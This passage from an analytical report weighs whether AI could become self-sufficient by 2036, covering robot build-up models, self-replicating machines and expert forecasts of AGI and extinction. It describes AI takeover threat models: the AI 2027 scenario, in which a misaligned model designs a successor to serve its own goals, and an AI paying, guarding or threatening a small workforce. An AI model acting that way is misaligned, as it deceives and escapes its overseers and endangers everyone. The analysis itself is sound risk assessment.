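Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up later, as experience makes robots cheaper. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. They suggest the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. That stage involves nanotechnology, which the next section covers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that such animals prove physical things can double very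 quickly, but calls the comparison weak evidence about AI. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong raised the more specific limit that a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make its successor's panels, which takes time however intelligent its managers are. For 2036, the initial doubling time of about a year matters far more than the eventual limit.

### Growth is not the same as independence

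All these growth models assume that machines can already do every necessary job, which Lee doubts. Binder says that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he concedes that they may be right. He also argues that a few tasks machines can't do wouldn't slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from other jobs could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

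That is a good answer for an economist, but it doesn't help with Cotra's test, because a boom could make AI far more powerful without making it self-sufficient. An economy that had grown 20-fold but still relied on people for one essential task in 20 would stop soon after they died. Its owners might never have paid to automate that task, as with the last 1% of each job that Lee describes.

A slow or small economy could also be self-sufficient, provided it built machines faster than they wore out. Binder's growth rates already subtract wear, and they stay well above zero even when robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects. This is his most useful result for judging the claim, because it means fully capable machines would have plenty of output left after replacing what wore out, even if they never doubled in a year.

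Neither Binder nor Davidson and Hadshar work out the smallest set of mines, factories and power stations that could keep AI running. Binder's equations let any industry shrink in proportion, so an economy a thousandth of the size would contain a thousandth of a lithography factory, but real industries have minimum sizes. His tables also average very different products, and the American chip plants of 2017 could not have made today's leading AI chips. The smallest complete economy might need far fewer robots than his model produces by the eighth year, but it would still need at least one working plant of every essential kind, including those that supply ASML.

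The models also describe what industry could do rather than what people will choose to do. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The comment is broadly fair, because his model of the first doubling assumes a single planner who invests in exactly the right industries. Real companies would compete for the same machine tools, build some factories in the wrong places and wait for permits.

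Binder does give reasons to expect the growth to happen. The profits would be enormous, countries would fear falling behind, and if one government banned the robots, another would allow them. These are good reasons to think somebody would eventually try, but weaker support for any particular date. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But the claim has a 2036 deadline, so three years of slow adoption could decide whether it comes true.

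### The robot build-up in AI 2027

The best-known story of a fast build-up is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research before anything else. In September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any person and thinks about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 doesn't have the goals its makers intended. In one of the story's two endings, an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it anyway, and Agent-4 designs a successor whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

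In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Kokotajlo explained that the outside world has changed little by this stage. Most people still do their old jobs, and the superintelligent systems lack bodies. He suggested that a company in that position would buy car factories and convert them to make robots, including humanoids and mining and construction machines. It would pay millions of people, even untrained ones, to work in special economic zones under AI direction, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. The robots would then do more of the work and build more factories. In the scenario, the transformation takes about a year, and AI takes over by 2030.

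Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated that year by looking at how quickly the American economy changed during the Second World War and guessing that superintelligent managers could change an economy about five times faster. To support the guess, Kokotajlo argued that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, people haven't reached the limit of this ability, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He stressed that the real build-up could be faster or slower.

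The comparison makes it plausible that better management would help a lot, but not that every step could go five times faster. At that rate, Ford's factory conversion would have taken about two months instead of eight to ten. Some steps depend more on physics and chemistry than on management. Binder allows time, even with AI in charge, for concrete to set, furnace linings to cure and new chip plants to raise the share of chips that work. Converting existing car factories avoids some of these waits, which is a point in Kokotajlo's favour, but building the new reducer plants and power stations would still involve them.

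His guess makes a large difference to the 100-million example. With yearly doublings, that build-up took a little over six years from the start of the surge. If AI made all of it five times faster, it would take about 15 months, and the surge could begin as late as autumn 2035. If AI only doubled the speed, the latest start would be late 2033. The scenario's dates for superintelligence have since changed, as discussed with the other forecasts, but that doesn't make the fivefold guess any more certain.

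Without such help, the surge has to begin by about mid-2030, and sooner if growth is slower. By then, robots would only have to be useful enough for companies to want millions of them, even if they couldn't yet do every job. If Cotra is right that software is the main problem, later updates could teach the same robots the harder work. But robots with poor hands would have to be replaced, which would use up years of production. Factories could therefore build enough robots by the end of 2036, but someone who expects useful general-purpose robots only in late 2033 also has to expect a build-up about twice as fast as the one in the example.

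## Routes that need few robots

If capable robots come too late for factories to build enough of them, AI would need another way to get physical work done. It could direct people, who already number in the billions, or develop something that multiplies much faster than robots.

### Human hands

AI could direct human workers using little more than a phone. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, imagine manual workers carrying cameras and microphones so that AI can watch them and advise them in real time. Someone who had never seen a substation could hold a part up to the camera and be told where to install it. AI could also coordinate many crews on one project and change the plan as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to come before fully automated factories because it needs better AI but no better machines. How quickly it spread would depend on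 regulation and how well people adapted.

One LessWrong reader of Forethought's note asked why an AI would instruct people when it could take over an old factory and repurpose some drones. That may work for routine production, but AI would want people mainly for the awkward jobs that drones can't do. Lee hopes people would refuse to live under an AI's instructions, but many might accept it for good pay, since delivery drivers already follow an app's instructions all day.

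Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people such a system would need. She suggested a few thousand, and he thought tens of millions more likely. The answer depends on whether one counts hours of work or places that need a person. Suppose the AI supply chain has 20 million workers. If robots did 99% of the work, the rest would occupy 200,000 people, and at 99.99% it would occupy only 2,000. But suppose the chain also has 200,000 essential sites, and a tenth of them have some urgent job that only a person can do. Keeping one person on hand around the clock at those 20,000 sites would take about 84,000 people, most of them idle most of the time. If the jobs could wait a week, a travelling crew of five might look after 20 sites, and 5,000 people would be enough. These inputs are invented, but they show that Cotra's estimate requires that robots rarely need help and that faults can wait. Lee's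 would require far less automation than the 99% he describes, or a count that includes the farmers, doctors and others who support the workers.

A smaller workforce would give AI more power over everyone else. If 50 million people keep an AI system running, they can stop it by refusing to work, so it has to keep most of them reasonably content. It could pay, guard or threaten 5,000 people much more easily, which is why Cotra thinks the size of the workforce matters for takeover scenarios. A smaller workforce also weakens the protection that RAND saw in AI's need for human support, because an AI with a small, loyal workforce could survive a disaster that killed nearly everyone else.

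None of this makes AI self-sufficient. In Cotra's test everyone dies, including the technicians with earpieces, and the machines they maintained would start to fail. A technician aged 25 in 2036 might keep working until the 2070s, which would give AI decades to build replacements, but humanity would not be extinct while that technician was alive. Human labour can help make the 2036 claim true only by speeding up robot construction or by doing the laboratory work for a different technology.

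### Technology that copies itself

Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than the best human experts) directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines could make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots did.

The best argument that such machines are possible is that nature is full of them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) classes living things as natural replicators and notes their likeness to the self-copying machine that von Neumann described. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and can double in number in less than a day. Like all living cells,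 they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and build whatever protein the instructions specify.

Small things can copy themselves quickly partly because they have more surface relative to their volume. A sphere of radius *r* has 3/*r* units of surface for each unit of volume, so a cell a tenth as wide can take in ten times as much material for its size. Complexity slows copying. According to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, even the fastest-dividing human cells need about eight hours to copy their DNA and roughly 15 more for the other steps. That is still far faster than a robot economy, which might take a year or so to double.

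At such speeds, manufacturing would hardly affect the date, because nearly all the time would pass before the first gram of self-copying material existed. After 43 doublings, that gram would have grown heavier than 100 million humanoid robots. With enough energy and raw material, this would take about six weeks at one doubling a day, or ten months at one a week.

Energy does not necessarily rule this out. How long solar panels take to collect the energy to make new ones depends on the panels. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for the shortest possible time but leaves out machines that build things atom by atom. One of Forethought's readers mentioned duckweed, a plant that collects enough sunlight to double in a day or two.

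Biology doesn't prove that such machines could sustain AI, because algae only make more algae. AI needs computing hardware and electricity, so its replicators would have to build those things or build the machines that do. They would also have to follow orders, and Davidson and Hadshar admit in a footnote that fruit flies breed quickly but can't run software, since no code exists that a fly's brain can read. Another reader suggested growing masses of small creatures and turning them into large biological robots, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. The robots could then build ordinary mines and factories. That would avoid having to grow a computer chip, but somebody would still have to design an animal that could work as a miner.

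People who try to manufacture with living cells have found it hard. According to Grow by Ginkgo, the magazine of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, engineered organisms can make medicines, fuels and materials in the laboratory, but industrial production takes much more than putting a cell in a vat and waiting.

Lee's point that nobody can build a bird applies here too. If Anyone Builds It also compares birds with aircraft but argues the opposite, since aircraft can carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as any bird can. Both observations are true, because engineers can beat nature at one task, such as carrying cargo, long before they can match everything an organism does. But this route depends on reproduction, which no aircraft has achieved. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find some way to replace the human body, but that this might take a new approach and decades of development.

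### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

A more ambitious proposal is to replace cells with tiny machines made of stiff materials like diamond. The bonds that hold diamond together are much stronger than the forces that hold a folded protein in shape. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler worked out how such machines might build things by moving molecules into exactly the right place. *If Anyone Builds It* describes his calculations as deliberately cautious and says they would allow tiny factories that double in number every hour.

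The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought this was impossible. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, that there isn't room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. In an exchange published in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that ribosomes build precise structures without them. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make.

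The physicist Richard Jones later made a different objection in his book *Soft Machines*. At this scale, heat constantly shakes everything and surfaces cling together. Cells use the shaking and clinging to assemble themselves, but both would interfere with stiff little gears. Jones's argument counts against Drexler's machines more than against engineered biology. In 2006, a review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such manufacturing might work, and it called for experiments. Self-copying machines are possible, since cells exist, but Drexler's supporters have not built one.

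In Forethought's note, nanotechnology is the last of three stages, after AI-directed labour and robot factories. Davidson and MacAskill call this stage "atomically precise manufacturing" in *When will AI transform the physical world?* If it comes last, robot factories will already have made AI self-sufficient, so nanotechnology can't shorten the wait. Several readers doubted that order. One suspected that a superintelligent AI might need only a single laboratory and a few days, which would make most of the analysis irrelevant. Davidson and Hadshar themselves allow that AI might develop nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first.

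### How far thinking can replace experiments

Whether the laboratory stage takes days or decades depends largely on how many experiments it needs. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* illustrates the problem with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse doesn't make the trip ten times as fast, because the hour in the shop stays the same. In general,

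speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*),

where *w* is the share of the time that doesn't get faster and *s* is how much faster everything else gets. For the shopping trip, *w* is a third and *s* is 10, so the trip goes only 2.5 times as fast.

Suppose people would need 40 years to invent a useful self-copying machine, with ten of those years spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thought instantly would still need ten years unless it also reduced the waiting.

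The website argues that AI could do this, because good reasoners can often find the answer in data they already have, choose a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. They can also design a device that works whichever theory is true. The site cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods, and mapped most of the genome in its last two years. It also argues that careful thinkers could accept Einstein's general relativity before the eclipse test of 1919, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

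These examples show that the waiting can shrink, but not that it can nearly disappear. The genome project still took 13 years, even though its scientists already knew how to read DNA when they began. Einstein's theory made a precise prediction about a planet and a star, but a self-copying machine would contain thousands of interacting parts, and a small error in any of them might stop it working.

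AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a better example for the optimists. It can produce an answer in minutes that used to take months or years of laboratory work. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century, and no similar archive exists for artificial replicators.

More recent evidence also suggests that AI speeds up experiments but does not replace them. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The companies were judging their own work, and improving a known recipe is far easier than inventing a new kind of machine. Still, a laboratory that can run tens of thousands of tests under AI direction removes some of the waiting that Lee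 expects.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI which has taken over AI research will learn new skills, including skills in robotics, mining and chipmaking, from far less data than today's models need. That would help AI more with jobs people can already do than with technologies nobody has ever made work.

### A separate probability

Cotra says it is hard to justify a very low probability for this route, and that she and Lee also disagree about how quickly systems much smarter than people could discover radically new technology. Her caution is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a high probability either. Epoch AI quotes her as expecting an advanced AI civilization to develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. It replies that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular inventions would be.

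Epoch AI recommends choosing one technology, stating what AI can do, and estimating how long the work would take. It gives rockets as an example of what careful analysis can achieve. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a liquid-fuel rocket could reach space. One did 41 years later, but nobody could have used his equation to predict when that would happen.

Until somebody does this work for self-copying machines, a judge should give them a probability of their own. Let *R* mean that robots make AI self-sufficient by the end of 2036, and *N* that self-copying technology does. Then

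P(*S*) = P(*R*) + P(*N* without *R*).

The last term is the product of three probabilities. Suppose a judge gives a 40% chance that superintelligent AI exists by the end of 2031 but robots don't make AI self-sufficient by the deadline. In that case, the judge gives a 10% chance that the AI produces working replicators in time and, if it does, a 50% chance that the replicators can supply its power and computing hardware. Multiplying these gives 2%. Raising the chance of working replicators from 10% to 50% raises the result to 10%, so most of the disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments.

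A few per cent seems reasonable for 2036. Living cells show that fast self-copying is possible, but nobody has built anything similar that could maintain a data centre, and little time is left for experiments. The judge should write this reason beside the number and keep both separate from the estimate for robots, because different news should change each estimate. A surge in humanoid production would be a reason to raise P(*R*), but only progress in the laboratory, or in AI's ability to do without laboratory work, should raise the probability of this route.

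## What experts and forecasters say about dates

Cotra and Lee are unusual in giving odds for self-sufficient AI itself. Most published forecasts are for other events, such as AI that can replace AI researchers or a disaster that kills a million people. Readers can still use these forecasts as a check, but they first need to find out who made each one, which event and deadline the forecaster meant, and what the forecaster assumed. Headlines usually leave out at least one of these details.

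### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. The survey covered two milestones, both assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. AI Impacts defines the first, high-level machine intelligence, as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

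In the combined answers, high-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Full automation of labour had a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

Full automation of labour is closer to what a self-sufficient AI population needs, because it covers every occupation, including the mechanic who goes out to a broken-down mining truck. The word "task" can easily suggest only work done on a screen. The milestone is stricter than Cotra's test in that it includes jobs AI could survive without, such as hairdressing, but looser in that it requires only that the machines could exist, not that they are already in place. Even so, its 10% date of 2037 is the survey's closest match to the proposition about 2036.

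The 50% date for full automation is 69 years after the one for high-level machine intelligence. This is hard to explain, because full automation should arrive no later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation. Each respondent answered about only one of the milestones, so none had to notice the contradiction.

The full-automation group may have given later dates because it was first asked about particular occupations, including surgeon, and had to think of one that would be among the last to go. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest job will probably give a later date. This explanation is likelier than the one the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI Impacts Survey*, that people may expect society to keep AI out of at least one job. The survey told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage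 in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt. If the earlier questions are the reason, the later answer may be the more useful one here, because a single job that machines can't do could stop the whole supply chain.

The wording of the question also affects the dates people give. AI Impacts asks some people for the year when a milestone becomes 50% likely and others for its probability by a given year, and the second group's answers imply later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes merging the two milestones into one forecast, though with only moderate confidence. It more strongly recommends showing the range of answers instead of a single date.

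The same label can also refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from a much earlier poll, which Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It is far easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The poll's 170 respondents put the 50% date at 2040, earlier than in any AI Impacts survey, but for this easier milestone.

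AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the 50% dates moved earlier, to 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation of labour. The gap between them shrank to 56 years, but it still has no clear explanation. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a reply, and the analysis included 1,580 people. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. AI Impacts also did not select respondents for their knowledge of how chip factories or power grids work.

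### The same researchers on extinction

The most quoted result is the median chance of disaster, which was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reproduces the wording used for the event: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes futures in which everyone survives under AI rule, and it has no deadline. A researcher who answered 10% might put most of that risk after 2042, when high-level machine intelligence becomes more likely than not.

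Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The average rose only from about 16% to 18.3%. In 2023, a separate group gave a median of 10% for the same disaster caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. A disaster can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause, so the wording of the question, or chance differences between groups, can change the median by as much as it rose in the later survey.

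The answers behind the median also varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Some researchers object to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to join the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics also declined, the survey's median is too high. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and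 worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

Chatbots' answers add little evidence. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got a typical answer of 10%, but notes that the models probably repeat published polls and reflect how companies trained them to answer.

### Tournaments and panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how to predict rare events, ran a tournament on the chance of human extinction by specific dates. Experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, debated their estimates for months. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. The median AI expert gave AI a 0.02% chance of causing extinction by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%.

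IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the experts' estimate. The article leaves out the superforecasters' estimate, which was about eight times lower.

The forecasts give no figure for the end of 2036, so it has to be estimated from those for 2030 and 2050. If the risk built up evenly between those years, the experts' forecasts would imply about 0.3% and the superforecasters' about 0.01%. These are the lowest serious estimates available, but the forecasters finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

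The institute now runs a regular panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty.

In the panel's April and May 2026 survey, experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters gave 2047. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the definition doesn't require robots. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their median date therefore implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of that 80%.

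The institute can't easily decide when AGI has arrived, so it asks whether most panellists will agree that it has. Questions like this are easy to misreport. In 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after readers objected. The two differ because an expert could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

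The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, which could still leave more than seven billion alive. According to a Bloomberg article about these forecasts, published in a Greek version on insider.gr, nobody knows whether AI will kill us all. It probably won't, the article says, but the odds are worryingly high.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a much lower threshold. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. A million deaths would count as catastrophic, and so would $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005.

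Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a question on when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must pass several tests, one of which requires a robot to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. In July 2026 the median date among about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. If they are right, the general-purpose robots that Lee doubts could be on their way about four years before the ten years are up, although assembling a model car on a table is easier than repairing a damaged transformer in a storm.

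### AI Futures' moving dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since it published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. By the end of that year, progress seemed slower than in the scenario. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reports that Kokotajlo's estimate was then "around 2030" and that the group's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034.

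*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates slightly earlier again.

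Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

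The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They also extended several trends, such as the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic, and most of these projections put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would overturn the conclusion.

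In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He otherwise welcomes the shorter dates but worries that some people are overreacting.

Such estimates can change a good deal when forecasters assume a particular condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether six years of AI progress could soon fit into two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. METR's report suggested that part of this condition had been met.

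AI Futures' milestones don't require robots, so they are not forecasts of self-sufficient AI, but they help show how much time there would be to develop robots before the deadline. In the 100-million-robot example, the surge in production had to begin by about mid-2030. If AI could do all office work by the end of 2027, it would have about two and a half years to develop robots worth buying in such numbers.

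| Who gave the forecast | Event | By when | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | No major disruption to science | 50% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | No major disruption to science | 50% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline | None | Median 10% |
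| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | 0.02%, 1.1%, 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for each of 18 risks | 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 | 50% |
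| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI that can also assemble a model car | October 2032 | None | 50% |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can replace human AI researchers | End of 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | Over 50% |

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes, he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He gave no probability, and "could" is consistent with even a very small one.

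Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and did give a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

The two statements were soon confused. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly in its body, but the summary at the top refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade", which moves his deadline forward by about six years.

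Hubinger's forecast is the most relevant individual forecast here because it is about the death of every human and covers the ten years to September 2036. His 10% is over 30 times the probability that the 2022 tournament's experts implied for that date, and about 1,000 times the superforecasters' figure. He knows much more about recent AI than they did. However, the lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence, though a reason to worry, doesn't explain why the probability should be 10% rather than 1% or 40%. Axios says that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

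Hinton's support was guarded. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He was accepting a number already in the news, so his answer shouldn't count as a second independent estimate.

Other insiders' estimates are for different events. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list an estimate of about 50% for extinction, with no stated deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.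 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a statement by Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. He wrote that "most people could die" if that happened, which falls short of extinction.

AI company employees who speak out are not representative of their colleagues. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of the big AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview,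 and that safety team members are overrepresented.

Some critics suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. This is a fair reason for caution about any company's claims, but Coxon had just left, and safety researchers were giving similar numbers years earlier. The AI researcher Kohout, in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026), traces the warnings to an ideology common in the technology industry. A forecaster's motive or ideology doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. The essay that lists the insiders' numbers objects on substance, noting that although AI systems can now rewrite parts of their own code and improve their ability to make further changes, this doesn't by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The dispute over METR's report is largely about whether such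 an acceleration has begun.

On 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. If the companies do slow down, the conditions behind Williams's forecast and AI Futures' dates will no longer hold. Warnings still became more urgent after METR's report in November. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland is very worried that people could lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months.

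Both are talking about loss of control, which Dalrymple placed years before extinction. In the same discussion, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence by it.

### Who has been right so far

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Early mistakes like his made later researchers wary. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

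When forecasters have been wrong about AI software recently, they have mostly expected progress to be slower than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-range questions from its 2022 tournament and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Cotra's January guess about time horizons proved too low within seven weeks. In August, the most aggressive version of AI Futures' model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now believes had happened by November.

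Forecasters have erred in both directions. AI Futures had to push its dates back in 2025 before bringing them forward, and a group that revises every few months will sometimes be reacting to noise. The tournament's forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies that depend on building things, such as cheap green hydrogen. Lee made the same mistake in expecting to see Starship's delivery robots everywhere. Anyone judging the claim therefore has good reason to move the surveys' software dates earlier, but much less reason to do the same for robots, mines and power stations.

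### Why extinction forecasts can't be scored

We can check a forecaster's probabilities by counting how many of the events they called 10% likely happened, which should be about one in ten. This check doesn't work for human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to record it.

Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. If a judge finds two forecasters equally credible, and one gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance while the other gives it 0.01%, then the first gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99.99%. If people are still alive at the deadline, the judge should move from even odds to about 53% in favour of the second forecaster. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that extinction can occur after a low estimate and survival after a high one, so a single outcome doesn't show that either estimate was wrong. Over many rounds,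 a forecaster who always said zero would have a perfect record for as long as people survived.

Humanity's past survival can't show how accurate forecasts of extinction from AI are. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate, based on how long our genus has lasted, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year, or less than 1 in 87,000 over a decade. That estimate covers risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, but not AI, which didn't exist over the period it draws on.

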